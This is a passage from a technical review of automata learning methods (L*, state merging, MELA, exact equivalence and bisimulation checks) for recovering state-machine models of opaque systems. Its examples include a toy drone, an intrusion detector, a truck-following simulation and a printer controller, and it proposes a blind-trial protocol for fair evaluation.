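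A small alphabet does not always make a model easier to learn. The researchers also tried making each value of each input a separate event, which gives only $3 + 10 \times 2 = 23$ events. But then the machine has to store the latest value of every input, and these values can form up to 3,072 combinations for each state of the module. Neither L\* nor the second algorithm they used could learn a model this way.

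That second algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, could observe and set the module's internal variables. It put the module into a known state, tried every event, added any new states to a queue and continued until the queue was empty. With the 1,536-event alphabet, this took 68 seconds and gave a machine with 37 states, which minimised to six. Two of the seven states in the original design have the same future behaviour, so a correct learner should find six. Comparing the 68-second run with a failed 13-hour run shows how much it helps to read and set internal variables, which nobody can do on an opaque system.

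The researchers compared the learned model with one they had built by hand from the code, and they simulated the learned model alongside the actual code. They found no discrepancy. They also entered a sequence of inputs known to trigger a bug in the module, and the learned model reproduced the bug. This last check is the most convincing, because a model of the intended design would not have contained the bug. However, the team already knew which inputs to try, so the check does not show that anyone would have found the bug from the model alone.

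Selvaraj and colleagues call this validation "rather superficial". It relied on visual inspection and comparison of simulations, which cannot cover every sequence. They chose a single module whose code they already knew, and they acknowledge that it may have been unusually easy to learn. They also warn that reducing the alphabet by hand takes considerable knowledge of the module and can introduce errors.

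The purpose of the study was to get formal models of a company's own code, so using inside knowledge was reasonable. But the study does not show that anyone could learn an opaque lane-change manager. The method that succeeded with L\* included reading the decision logic, which no tester can do with closed software. If an opaque module responded to a fifth combination of the six inputs, no amount of testing with the 12-event alphabet would reveal that response.

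L\*'s failure on the larger alphabets is better evidence about opaque systems than its success on the smallest one, because an outsider with the same 1,536 events and no code would have done no better. To test a method that outsiders can use, researchers would have to derive the alphabet from public documentation or recorded runs, fix it before looking at the code, and report the result even if the learner fails.

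### Turning continuous signals into symbols

Selvaraj and colleagues could use true-or-false inputs because they connected to the program at a point where other parts had already turned measurements into decisions. A tester working from outside usually sees the measurements themselves, such as speed, height or battery charge. The tester has to divide these into intervals, and the choice of boundaries matters a great deal.

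Suppose the flying drone in the example turns back when its charge falls below 20%, but the experimenter doesn't know this and uses the symbol "low" for any charge below 50%. Readings of 15% and 40% are then both "low", although only the first makes the drone turn back. The same sequence of symbols therefore leads to different outputs.

Intervals that are too fine create too many states when the system stores the number. Suppose instead that the take-off command includes a target height, and that the drone reports this height when it turns back. F then becomes one state for each height interval. With two intervals, the machine has four states, and with 50 it has 52. Finer intervals also spread recorded runs over more symbols, so more combinations of state and symbol never appear in the data.

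Ayoughi and colleagues developed a method called MELA that finds the intervals from recorded runs. It first selects inputs by *information gain*, which measures how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the input $X$ is known.

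In an example with 16 battery readings from the flying drone, four are below 20%, four are between 20% and 50%, and eight are above 50%. The drone turns back at the four lowest readings and flies on at the other 12, so the initial uncertainty about its output is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a reading is below 20% removes all of this uncertainty. Knowing only whether it is below 50% leaves 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31 bits, because readings below 50% are split evenly between the two outputs and those above 50% all give the same output.

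MELA always keeps the inputs named in the system's written requirements. It keeps other inputs only if their information gain is above a threshold. For each numeric input it keeps, it then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the value below 454?", to predict the system's reported state. It keeps the boundaries next to groups that are large and uniform enough, which in the experiments meant that a group contained at least 20% of the data and that at least 70% of the group was in a single reported state. In an example for the network intrusion detector, this produced three intervals for the number of traffic flows, with boundaries at 454 and 3,500.

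The size requirement is a drawback for studying unusual behaviour. A boundary between two rare conditions, such as a low battery and a critically low one, would disappear if neither group made up a fifth of the data.

After the conversion to symbols, two runs may still contradict each other. Their inputs and outputs match up to some point, and then the same input is followed by different outputs. MELA first tries to resolve this with a deeper tree and finer intervals. If that fails, it repeatedly removes the run that conflicts with the most others until no contradictions are left.

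Such a rule tends to remove the exception. Imagine 100 recorded flights that begin with a take-off and then a battery reading. In 99 of them the reading is 40% and the drone flies on, while in the last it is 15% and the drone turns back. If the boundary is at 50%, both readings count as the same input, so the last flight conflicts with the other 99, and each of those conflicts only with it. Removing the last flight would discard the only evidence for R. A finer tree would probably separate 15% from 40% first, and only about 0.1% of the runs in the experiments had to be removed. However, Ayoughi and colleagues acknowledge that removal may exclude rare behaviour. Anyone searching for hidden behaviour should examine the removed runs individually.

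### How much the boundaries matter

Ayoughi and colleagues tested MELA on the intrusion detector (the network monitor from the earlier sections) and on a Simulink model of an aircraft autopilot. The baseline was again equal-width intervals. The first row of the table repeats the comparison from the previous section, and the other rows show how far its result holds elsewhere. The number of input symbols is in brackets.

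| Recorded runs | Numeric input | States with MELA's intervals | States with equal-width intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector, three reported states seen | Number of flows | 3 (5) | 290 (5) |
| Intrusion detector, all five reported states seen | Number of flows | 47 (5) | 410 (5) |
| Intrusion detector, all five reported states seen | Unanswered flows | 121 (5) | 178 (5) |
| Autopilot, climbing | Pitch wheel | 53 (3) | 76 (3) |
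| Autopilot, climbing | Throttle | 133 (2) | 180 (1) |
| Autopilot, descending | Throttle | 126 (2) | 178 (1) |

Badly placed boundaries add states to the learned model because one input symbol then covers several behaviours. The learner can attribute the different outputs only to differences in what came before, and it needs extra states to represent those differences.

The throttle results are an extreme case. Equal-width intervals left a single input symbol, so the input carried no information. A deterministic machine with one input symbol can follow only one path, so the learned model's 180 states represent moments in the flight and are unrelated to the throttle.

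Across all 15 comparisons, MELA's models had 54% fewer states on average. A model can also have too few states and be wrong, like the two-state drone model in the first section, so Ayoughi and colleagues also measured accuracy on runs they had not used for learning. MELA's models were 42% more accurate on average, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the 15 comparisons.

The evidence is much stronger for the intrusion detector than for the autopilot. For the detector, seven of MELA's nine models reached 100% accuracy on 500 test runs. A model that was wrong on one run in 100 would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500 independent runs. However, the longest test runs were only about half as long as the runs used for learning, because long runs took a lot of resources to produce. The test could therefore have missed behaviour that appears only late in a run.

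Ayoughi and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test runs that the model accepts. The autopilot had six test runs for climbing and six for descending. The three climbing models reached 100%, but a model that was wrong on one run in five would still pass six independent runs about 26% of the time. The three descending models scored 86.96%, which is not a possible share of six runs, so the score presumably includes credit for parts of runs.

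Faghihi's thesis compared MELA with manually chosen inputs and ranges on a Simulink autopilot, and the benefits were smaller. MELA reduced the number of states and transitions by 11.6% on average and improved accuracy by 18.5%. One of the thesis's example trees sorts flights into four possible outcomes. The most common outcome made up 54% of the data in the most uniform group and 26% in the least uniform, where an even split would give 25%. Boundaries like these barely separate one behaviour from another, so a learner that uses them starts with poor symbols.

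MELA comes much closer to equal access than the lane-change study did. The intrusion detector reports its own state, and the autopilot's outputs come from its altitude, so an outsider could see both. MELA also selected the same inputs from the data that a domain expert or the documentation had identified, which suggests that it would not need an expert to choose the inputs for an opaque system. However, the models of the intrusion detector include whether the traffic was an attack. The researchers knew this because they had generated the traffic, but someone with only recorded traffic from a customer's network would have to guess.

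Neither experiment compared the learned model with a true state machine. For the autopilot, the "states" that the model predicts are three possible outcomes of the flight rather than modes of the software: the aircraft misses the target altitude, reaches it with small oscillations, or reaches it and holds it steadily. To use the autopilot as a reference system, researchers would have to build a reference machine that gives the same three outputs.

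The sampling rate is also part of the abstraction because, as Faghihi points out, it defines what one step of the learned machine means. Ayoughi and colleagues recorded the intrusion detector every ten seconds and the autopilot every second. If the detector entered and left a state within ten seconds, that state might never appear in the learner's data. The reference and the opaque system should therefore be sampled at the same rate, or at least at rates that are equally fast relative to how quickly each system changes.

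Researchers should, however, find new boundaries for the opaque drone by running the whole procedure again on its recordings, with the settings they fixed on the reference. If the reference drone turns back at 20% charge and the opaque drone at 25%, the reference's boundary would put readings of 22% and 60% into the same interval, although the opaque drone responds to them differently.

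## Learning the model without using inside knowledge

Once an interface is in place, the learning can be active or passive. On the example drone, active learning finds all three states, while passive learning from three short recordings finds two.

### Active learning with L\*

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L\*, the algorithm that the lane-change study used. L\* assumes a teacher who can answer two kinds of question about an unknown machine. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses a sequence of symbols and the teacher says whether the machine accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete model and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Shahbaz and Groz later adapted L\* to Mealy machines by replacing membership queries with *output queries*, which return the machine's outputs for a chosen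 input sequence.

Experimenters can answer an output query about a real drone by resetting it, sending the inputs and recording the outputs. They can't answer an equivalence query this way, because it concerns every possible input sequence and each run tests only one. They therefore run a set of test sequences instead and accept the model if they find no counterexample.

L\* stores the answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence $w$ of inputs already sent, each column for a suffix $e$ sent after it, and the cell contains the outputs for the suffix:

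$$T(w, e) = \lambda(\delta(q_0, w), e)$$

where $\delta(q_0, w)$ is the state that the machine reaches from its initial state after $w$. Two rows with the same contents count as the same state until a new column separates them.

For the drone, the columns are the single inputs t, d and b. The learner starts with the row for the empty sequence, which gives "climb", "none", "none". It then fills in the rows for the one-input sequences t, d and b. The rows for d and b match the first row, but the row for t doesn't, so t leads to a new state. The learner extends t by each input and finds another new row after t, b. Extending that sequence produces no new rows.

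| Inputs so far | t | d | b | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | climb | none | none | G |
| t | none | descend | turn | F |
| t, b | refuse | descend | none | R |
| d | climb | none | none | G |
| b | climb | none | none | G |
| t, t | none | descend | turn | F |
| t, d | climb | none | none | G |
| t, b, t | refuse | descend | none | R |
| t, b, d | climb | none | none | G |
| t, b, b | refuse | descend | none | R |

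The table is now *closed*, meaning that every one-input extension of the first three rows matches one of those three. The learner can read the model from it. The three different rows give three states, and the row for t, b, d shows that landing from R leads to G. This is the correct machine. The ten rows and three columns have 30 entries, each for a different input sequence. Nine of these sequences are the beginnings of longer ones in the table, so 21 runs provide all the entries.

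L\* would fill in the same table for the rival drone in the first section, which obeys the fifth take-off command in a row while returning, because none of the 30 sequences sends more than two take-off commands after the low-battery signal. Suppose a test sends t, b and five more t's, and the drone obeys the last one. L\* adds this counterexample and all its beginnings as rows. The entry for t in the row after four refusals now differs from the entry for t in the rows after fewer refusals.

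The row for three refusals still looks the same as the row for none, but t leads from them to different rows. This makes the table *inconsistent*, and L\* repairs it by adding the suffix t, t as a column. Two more repairs add t, t, t and t, t, t, t. R then splits into five states, one for each number of refusals from zero to four, which gives the model the correct seven states. So a single counterexample can expose four missing states once someone has found it.

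L\* must also be given the alphabet from the start, an assumption Worrell (2017) states explicitly in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*. Any inside knowledge used to define the alphabet, as in the lane-change study, therefore carries over into the model.

### Passive learning by state merging

Suppose now that nobody can send the drone chosen inputs, and the learner has only three recorded runs.

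| Recorded inputs | Recorded outputs |
|---|---|
| d t t d t | none, climb, none, descend, climb |
| b t t | none, climb, none |
| t b | climb, turn |

The usual method is *state merging*. It first builds a *prefix tree*, which has a node for each point the runs reached. Runs that begin the same way share nodes until they diverge. These three runs begin with different inputs, so they share only the starting node, and the tree has 11 nodes. The tree reproduces the recordings perfectly but predicts nothing else. The learner then generalises by merging nodes that could be the same state.

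The merge test compares recorded outputs. Two nodes are incompatible if the same input gave different outputs at each. If they pass the test, the learner must also merge the nodes they lead to on the same input, because a deterministic machine has only one next state for each state and input. These *implied merges* must pass the test too, or the learner rejects the whole merge.

*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a common way of ordering the merges. The learner keeps a set of states it has established as different from each other, starting with the root of the tree. It compares these states only with the nodes one step beyond them. A node that fits none of the states is added to the set as a new one. In the simplest version, the learner tries the shortest sequences first and accepts the first merge that passes.

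Call the starting state A. On the drone's recordings, the procedure runs as follows:

| Node after | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t | b gives "turn" here but "none" in A | New state, B |
| d | t gives "climb" here and in A | Merge into A; the node after d, t joins B |
| b | t gives "climb" here and in A | Merge into A; the node after b, t joins B |
| t, b | No recorded input follows | Merge into A |
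| d, t, t | d gives "descend" here but "none" in A; no conflict with B | Merge into B |
| d, t, t, d | t gives "climb" here and in A | Merge into A; the last node joins B |

(Merging the node after b into A also combines the node after b, t, t with the one after d, t, t.) All 11 nodes now belong to one of two states, and the learned model is:

| State | t (take off) | d (land) | b (low battery) |
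|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | climb → B | none → A | none → A |
| **B** | none → B | descend → A | turn → A |

A corresponds to the ground state and B to the flying state. The model merges the returning state into A because no recording continues after a low-battery signal in flight. It therefore predicts that a returning drone will climb if it receives a take-off command, although the real drone rejects it. The model does not mark this transition as a guess. Later sections use this *two-state model* to show how well different comparisons detect the error.

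The order of merges determined which mistake the learner made. The node after t, b would have fitted B equally well. If the learner had tried B first, it would have produced the "ground" and "airborne" model from the first section, in which a low-battery signal leaves the drone flying normally. Some algorithms score each merge by the number of comparisons that support it and choose the one with the highest score, but these two merges would tie.

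Adding the recording t b t would help only in part. Its last output, "refuse", conflicts with both A and B, so the learner would add a third state. But no recording would continue after the refusal, and the learner would send the drone from there to A. The model would then have the right number of states but still predict a climb on the second take-off command after the low-battery signal.

### What recordings can identify

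More data does not always solve the problem, even in principle. In 1967, Mark Gold showed that a learner cannot, in general, identify a language from positive examples alone. A language here is a set of permitted sequences, and a positive example is a member of that set. Gold's learner sees one example after another, revises its guess each time, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct language for good.

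Suppose the candidates are all the finite sets of take-off sequences, such as {t} and {t, tt}, and the infinite set of all such sequences. Someone shows the learner t repeatedly until it guesses {t}, which it must eventually do if it can identify that set. They then show it tt until it guesses {t, tt}, then ttt, and so on. Together, the examples make up the infinite set, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles. A learner that guessed the infinite set early would avoid this, but it would then be wrong about some finite set, and no positive example could correct it.

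Recordings of a deterministic Mealy machine contain more information than this. A run in which t gives "climb" also shows that t does not give "refuse" at that point, and this negative information makes the merge test possible. If every input sequence eventually appears in the recordings, state merging can converge on the correct machine. Learning from the three drone recordings failed because they covered too few input sequences.

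Gold's result matters more for logs that only list events. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) points out that such logs usually show what a system does but not what it doesn't do. The tool it describes compares frequencies instead, and merges two nodes if similar events follow them about equally often. The learned model therefore depends on how people used the system during recording, and a rare state may have too few visits for any statistical test to distinguish it from other states.

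A *characteristic sample* is a set of examples sufficient for a given algorithm to identify a given language. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) defines a class of machines as efficiently identifiable if, among other conditions, these samples grow only polynomially with the size of the machine. For the drone, the 21 runs behind L\*'s table are a characteristic sample for state merging, which recovers all three states from them. But whether a set of recordings is characteristic depends on the true machine, so nobody can check this for an opaque system.

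Even with a good sample, the smallest machine that fits it can be hard to find. Fortz and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. State merging uses a series of locally reasonable merges, so it may miss the smallest machine. Verwer and Hammerschmidt say that the best merge order depends heavily on the data and that finding it is an open problem.

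### Which method suits which system

Active learning is the better choice when runs need few resources, are safe and are easy to reset, as in a simulator. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) report in *LearnLib* that the system's speed in answering queries is typically a bottleneck. They recommend running several copies at once and storing answers for reuse. A tester with one physical drone can store answers but can't run copies. *Active vs. Passive* (2022), a comparison on network protocols, adds that setting up an active interface can take enough work to make the method impractical.

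Comparisons of how much data active and passive learning need seem to conflict because they use different kinds of recordings. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* reports that passive learning needed a significantly larger data set to cover the same behaviour when the inputs were random. *Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) argues that passive learning can approximate a model much faster when the recordings come from a fuzzer, a program that sends a system many unusual or malformed messages. A good fuzzer reaches states that random inputs rarely reach, and can also send malformed messages that an active learner's alphabet leaves out.

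An active learner might send a landing command over water or drain a battery in flight, so physical tests may have to exclude some input sequences. Learning from recorded flights avoids this risk, but the logs may lack rare safety-critical actions, as Hajnorouzi and colleagues observe of human drivers. If a manufacturer supplies a simulator without its code, an active learner can try dangerous sequences there, though any conclusion then applies to the simulator first.

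Noise is especially harmful to L\*, because a single wrong answer can create a false state. If each of the drone table's 30 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole table would be correct only 74% of the time. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 99% but triple the number of queries. Fortz and colleagues describe repetition as the standard remedy and warn that it makes large systems much harder to learn.

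Repetition works when there is one correct answer. If the system behaves randomly, the learned model needs to include probabilities. Von Berg and Aichernig tested several passive algorithms on a simulated car alarm that failed to register a closing door 10% of the time when the car was locked. From 200 random runs of 10 to 20 inputs, a standard probabilistic algorithm produced a model that was off by one state. A version that also scored the evidence for each merge and checked the merged states as a whole made one mistake, merging the faulty armed state with the normal one. Another algorithm treated rare outputs as recording errors and recovered a perfect model of the fault-free alarm.

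That last result would be a success if the recordings were noisy, but a failure if the fault were real. Anyone looking for hidden behaviour should therefore be wary of noise filters. MELA's removed runs deserve a second look for the same reason. Filtering is a bigger problem with AI agents, whose decisions can vary from run to run, because an unusual action may be neither noise nor a fault. A probabilistic model learned from many recorded runs suits these agents better than L\*, which needs a given sequence to produce the same answer every time.

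Timers also need special treatment. The University of Twente's *"Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers" accepted at QEST+FORMATS* (2025) announced the first algorithm that learns a class of Mealy machines with timers by querying a black box. Without such an algorithm, experimenters can use clock ticks or long waits as inputs.

### Systems with continuous motion

Systems that drive or fly combine software modes with continuous physical quantities, and engineers call them *hybrid*. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019) used active learning on one such system, mainly to decide what to test. The system was a simulated pair of remote-controlled trucks, the second of which followed the first automatically. The learner could set only the first truck's acceleration, using six symbols such as "brake" and "fast-acc". It received the distance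 between the trucks as one of seven ranges, the shortest of which counted as a crash. A separate output indicated driving in reverse.

After about 260,000 tests in 841 rounds, the learned machine had 6,011 states. The researchers stopped because they had used up their test budget, and they say further tests could have revealed more discrepancies. At two minutes a test, a campaign of this size on a physical system would take almost a year of continuous testing.

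The researchers used the unfinished machine to generate tests directed towards crashes. Each test began with random inputs, followed a path through the machine to a randomly chosen state, and then followed a path to a crash. They then trained a neural network on the outcomes to predict whether a sequence would end in a crash. The network misclassified 5.22% of unseen sequences when trained on 500 of these directed tests, compared with 7.23% when trained on 200,000 random tests.

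This is strong evidence that random driving is a poor way to find crashes, but the reduction in testing is smaller than it looks because the 500 tests came on top of the 260,000 that produced the machine. The unseen sequences also came from the crash-directed generator, which favours a network trained on similar tests. The final neural network is harder to inspect than a state machine, so it can't be compared with a reference machine state by state.

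The team also added a symbol to the alphabet partway through the study, representing two seconds of driving at constant speed. They did this because, in the early learned models, crashes seemed more likely after several time steps at constant speed. Someone without access to the code could have made the same change, since it was based on observed behaviour. But it shows how easily researchers can change a study's settings after seeing results.

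### What current tools add

Two open-source libraries now cover most of these methods. LearnLib, written in Java, concentrates on active learning of deterministic machines. Some of its newer algorithms choose each input based on the last output, so they need fewer queries to tell states apart. One of them, L#, records every observation in a tree and looks for nodes that cannot be the same state, which makes it similar to state merging. Frohme and colleagues also describe a feature that groups inputs with the same effect and separates them only when observations show a difference. If many inputs in a large alphabet behave alike, this grouping is an alternative to reading the code.

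AALpy is written in Python and also handles machines with random behaviour. In 2025, von Berg and Aichernig added a general form of state merging to it. They learned machines with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand runs in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Their version ran six to seven times slower than LearnLib on a standard set of problems, but this matters little when each recording takes longer to make than to process.

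Neither library solves the problem that the truck study ran into. In their 2026 survey, Fortz and colleagues still list a general learnable model with both timing and continuous quantities as a research goal. For now, a team studying a drone or car has to choose an abstraction first and then learn the machine that results from it.

According to Fortz and colleagues, both libraries also include a "perfect knowledge" equivalence check, which compares the learner's model with the true machine and returns a counterexample if they differ. This is useful for developing algorithms, but in a trial on a reference system it would give the learner help that an opaque system cannot provide. L\* would learn the rival drone's seven states immediately, and the result would not show whether ordinary testing could find the fifth take-off command.

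### A protocol for a fair trial

Inside knowledge can also influence the learning less visibly. Someone who knows about the drone's returning state will probably ask for more recordings after seeing the two-state model, while a team that has never seen the code would submit the model. The following protocol, modelled on blind trials in medicine, prevents this.

1. **Separate the people.** One team reads the code and extracts the reference machine. A second team does the learning and sees only the interface: the symbols, the connecting program and whatever documentation the opaque system's maker also publishes. If the reference is well-known open-source software, the second team should include nobody who has worked on it, and should not consult a language model that may have seen its code.

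2. **Collect recordings blindly.** For passive learning, whoever chooses the runs can reveal the answer. An engineer who knows about R might record a long flight after a low-battery signal without meaning to help. The recordings should come from ordinary use or from a generator with fixed settings, in amounts that the opaque system could also supply.

3. **Fix the settings.** Before the first run, the learning team writes down the alphabet or the procedure for finding it, the algorithm and software version, the order and scoring of merges, the number of repetitions and the treatment of contradictory runs. It tunes these on other systems.

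4. **Fix the stopping rule.** The rule may refer to a test budget, a time limit or a number of tests without a counterexample. It may not refer to the true number of states, and counterexamples may come only from running the system.

5. **Submit before comparing.** The learning team hands over its model before anyone shows it the reference machine. If the learner runs out of memory or time, the team submits the partial model and reports the failure. It also reports every attempt, since the best of ten models says little about the next one.

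6. **Log every use of inside knowledge.** The log records what someone learned, from whom, and what changed as a result. It should include small things, such as a hint that a timer lasts 100 milliseconds or the true state count used to choose test lengths.

For each entry in the log, the teams then ask whether testers of the opaque system could also have known it. In one of their car-alarm experiments, von Berg and Aichernig prevented the learner from merging states that differed in whether the car was locked or a door was open. Anyone who knows how cars work could have added that rule without seeing the alarm's code, so it would be acceptable in a trial. If testers could not have known what an entry records, the learning team should repeat the trial without that knowledge on a new reference system, because people cannot forget what they have seen.

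## Checking exact equivalence and planting hidden behaviour

Once the learning team has submitted its model, someone can compare it with the reference machine without running the system again.

### Comparing two machines pair by pair

The comparison feeds both machines the same inputs and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. It starts with the two initial states and tries each input in turn. If the outputs differ, the machines are not equivalent. If the outputs agree, the pair of next states goes on a list, unless it is already there. The comparison then moves to the next pair on the list and stops when it finds a difference or the list runs out.

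The pairs are the states of a *product machine*, which moves from one pair to the next by

$$(q, q') \to (\delta(q, i), \delta'(q', i))$$

for each input $i$, where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the transition functions of the two machines. The number of pairs is at most the number of states in one machine times the number in the other, so the check always ends.

The drone and the two-state model from the previous section can form at most six pairs of states. Each cell below gives the drone's output, the model's output and the next pair.

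| Pair | t (take off) | d (land) | b (low battery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(G, A)** | climb / climb → (F, B) | none / none → (G, A) | none / none → (G, A) |
| **(F, B)** | none / none → (F, B) | descend / descend → (G, A) | turn / turn → (R, A) |
| **(R, A)** | refuse / climb | | |

The two states in the third pair give different outputs on the first input checked, t. The inputs t, b lead to that pair, so t, b, t is a counterexample. The drone refuses the last command, but the model predicts a climb. The check takes pairs in the order it found them, so no shorter counterexample exists.

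The three-state model that L\* learned passes. Its only pairs are (G, G), (F, F) and (R, R), and the outputs agree on all nine combinations of pair and input. These nine comparisons cover every input sequence because no sequence can take the machines outside these three pairs.

Comparing tables is much easier than testing a device. When the same check compares the three-state model with the rival drone, which has a hidden response to the fifth take-off command, it finds the difference at the seventh pair of states. A random test of seven inputs would find it only once in 2,187 attempts on average.

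The number of pairs could become a problem for large machines, since two machines with 3,410 states each have 11.6 million possible pairs. In 1971, John Hopcroft and Richard Karp found a way to avoid checking most of them. If the check has already paired $p_1$ with $q_1$, $p_2$ with $q_1$, and $p_2$ with $q_2$, then $p_1$ and $q_2$ must also behave alike unless one of those three pairs fails. *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018) explains that the algorithm skips any pair that earlier pairs imply. Its running time is almost proportional to the combined number of states times the number of inputs, according to *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009). Heemstra, Martens and Wijs found in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) that a simpler version without these shortcuts also works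 well in practice on graphics processors. The exact check takes little effort compared with learning the model.

### Bisimulation

Many verification tools look for a *bisimulation* instead. This is a set $Z$ of pairs of states, one from each machine, that includes the two initial states. For every pair $(q, q')$ in $Z$ and every input $i$, it must satisfy

$$\lambda(q, i) = \lambda'(q', i) \quad \text{and} \quad (\delta(q, i), \delta'(q', i)) \in Z$$

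For each pair in the set, the outputs agree and the next pair is also in the set. The list of pairs from a successful check is such a set.

Two deterministic machines are equivalent exactly when there is a bisimulation $Z$ between them. If $Z$ exists, the machines start in a state pair from $Z$, and on each input they give the same output and move to another pair in $Z$, so they agree at every step of every input sequence. Conversely, if the machines are equivalent, the state pairs they reach on the same inputs form a bisimulation, because different outputs at any of those pairs would be a counterexample to equivalence.

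Systems that can behave randomly can satisfy one of the two notions but not the other. Suppose one drone chooses at random, when its battery runs low, whether to turn back or descend. Another makes the same random choice at take-off and stores it until the battery runs low. Both can produce exactly the same sequences of inputs and outputs, but there is no bisimulation between them because, after take-off, the first drone can still do either while the second can do only one.

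Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager, in *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking*, relied on this result when they used mCRL2, a set of verification tools, to compare learned models of the old and new versions of power-control software for a hospital radiology system at Philips. With nine inputs, the model of the old version had eight states and the model of the new version had three. The first counterexample showed that the new version failed to distinguish an ordinary shutdown from two service events. The existing tests had missed this fault. After a repair, a second counterexample, with five inputs, revealed a fault in the old version, which ignored the off button because an earlier command had left a flag set. Once the developers had fixed this too, the models were equivalent, and they remained so with all 12 inputs.

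Both machines in that comparison were learned, so either could have been wrong. Schuts and colleagues therefore replayed each counterexample on the software before attributing the difference to it. A match between two learned models is weaker evidence than a match with a reference machine, because the learner may have missed the same hidden behaviour in both.

### The printer controller

Smeenk and colleagues compared a learned model with a true machine on a much larger scale. They studied the Engine Status Manager, a program that moves Océ printers and copiers between statuses such as sleep, standby and running. It grants, postpones or ignores status requests from other components and coordinates the hardware. The study covered the whole procedure, from learning the model through inputs and outputs to comparing it exactly with a machine built from the design, although the manager is not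 an autonomous system.

An earlier attempt, described in Smeenk's *Applying Automata Learning to Complex Industrial Software* (2012), produced an incorrect model. The learner ran for 287 hours with 82 inputs, made 84 million learning queries and 131 million test queries, and produced a model with 4,252 states. Smeenk also built a reference machine by hand from the program's statecharts, flattened it, and compared it with the learned model using CADP, a verification toolbox that can check for bisimulation. CADP returned counterexamples that the test queries had missed.

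Smeenk fed these counterexamples back to the learner, which requires a reference, but ran out of time before the two machines matched. With one diagnostic mode left out of both, the learned model had 3,386 states and the reference machine had 4,048. The thesis reports this as 83.6% of the states learned, but this ratio of counts does not show that each of the 3,386 states behaves like one in the reference machine.

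The difficulty was finding counterexamples to incorrect models, not the learning itself. Trying every sequence of six inputs would have taken about 48 years at five milliseconds each, and the average state in the learned model was 18 inputs from the start.

Each test brings the system to a state already in the model, sends a few more inputs, and then checks which state the system has reached. This check can require many separate sequences, because each distinguishes only some states. For the 2015 study, Smeenk and colleagues changed the check to use an *adaptive distinguishing sequence*, in which each input depends on the last output, so that one run can separate many states. Some machines have no such sequence for all their states. For these, the algorithm produces one that narrows the state to a few candidates, which ordinary sequences then distinguish. On average, three test queries were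 enough to check a state.

The learner went through 114 hypotheses. It used about 30 million learning queries and 30 million test queries, and the final model had 77 inputs and 3,410 states. According to Schuts and colleagues, the work took less than nine hours because each query took about half a millisecond. The radiology software took about ten seconds per query. At that speed, 60 million queries would take 19 years, so this method would be impractical for a physical system of similar complexity.

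### The input that had to arrive eight times

Even the new tests missed that the printer software behaves differently during start-up if it receives one particular input eight times in a row. With 77 inputs to choose from, eight random inputs match this pattern about once in $77^8$ (1.2 quadrillion) attempts. At half a millisecond per attempt, that would take about 20,000 years on average. The first seven repetitions also reveal nothing unusual that could guide the learner towards the eighth.

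Smeenk and colleagues found the rule by examining the program's internal design. They then devised a strategy in which some tests use only inputs that matter during start-up. Choosing from fewer inputs makes repetition much more likely. If the set had five inputs, the chance of choosing eight correct inputs in a row would be 1 in 390,625. The new strategy found the counterexample, and CADP confirmed that the resulting model was equivalent to the reference machine.

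This settles claim 1 from the first section, that the learned model is correct for this program and these 77 inputs. Smeenk and colleagues acknowledge that without a reference, they could have ruled out counterexamples only up to a certain number of states. While reading the code to build the reference machine, Smeenk also found that one transition lacked some behaviour, and an Océ engineer confirmed that this was unexpected. The equivalence check could not have revealed this fault, because a correct learned model and a correct reference machine both reproduce it.

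The study supports claim 2, that the method recovers correct models of this kind of system, much less strongly. A team without the design would have submitted a model that lacked the start-up rule, and could not have detected the omission from its test results. The 2012 set-up also used inside knowledge in two other ways that would be impossible with an opaque printer. Smeenk grouped 83 inputs after confirming in the code that the inputs in each group always had the same effect, and modified the program to signal when it had finished responding, which made long waits unnecessary.

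In an experiment in the thesis, on a part of the program with 16 inputs and 34 states, the learner needed about 24,000 test queries on average to find its counterexamples. When Smeenk restricted the tests to sets of related inputs, it needed 116. But Smeenk had chosen those sets by hand, using knowledge of what each input was for.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives a way to choose such sets automatically, using only the current model. One rule keeps only the inputs that change the state within a few steps of the current state, so it drops start-up inputs once start-up is over. Another groups inputs that tend to occur in the same part of the model. The algorithm mixes tests from several rules with tests from the full alphabet, and more often uses the sources that have produced counterexamples so far.

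They tried it on 23 models of components from ASML's chip-making machines, with up to 289 states and 177 inputs. Within a fixed budget, the mixture learned 12 of the models correctly in at least 80% of runs, while a method closely related to the printer study's did so for three. On smaller models of network protocols, the improvement was slight.

This removes the need to read the code, but it might not have found the printer's start-up rule. The rules may drop an input that has done nothing so far, because it looks irrelevant in the current model. An input that triggers a hidden behaviour only after many repetitions would look the same. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that restricted tests can miss counterexamples, so they keep the full alphabet in the mixture.

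### Planting a hidden behaviour

The printer's start-up rule tested the learner on a single hidden behaviour that happened to be there. Researchers with a reference system can add as many hidden behaviours as they like by changing its code. They make the same change in the reference machine and measure how often the learner finds each behaviour.

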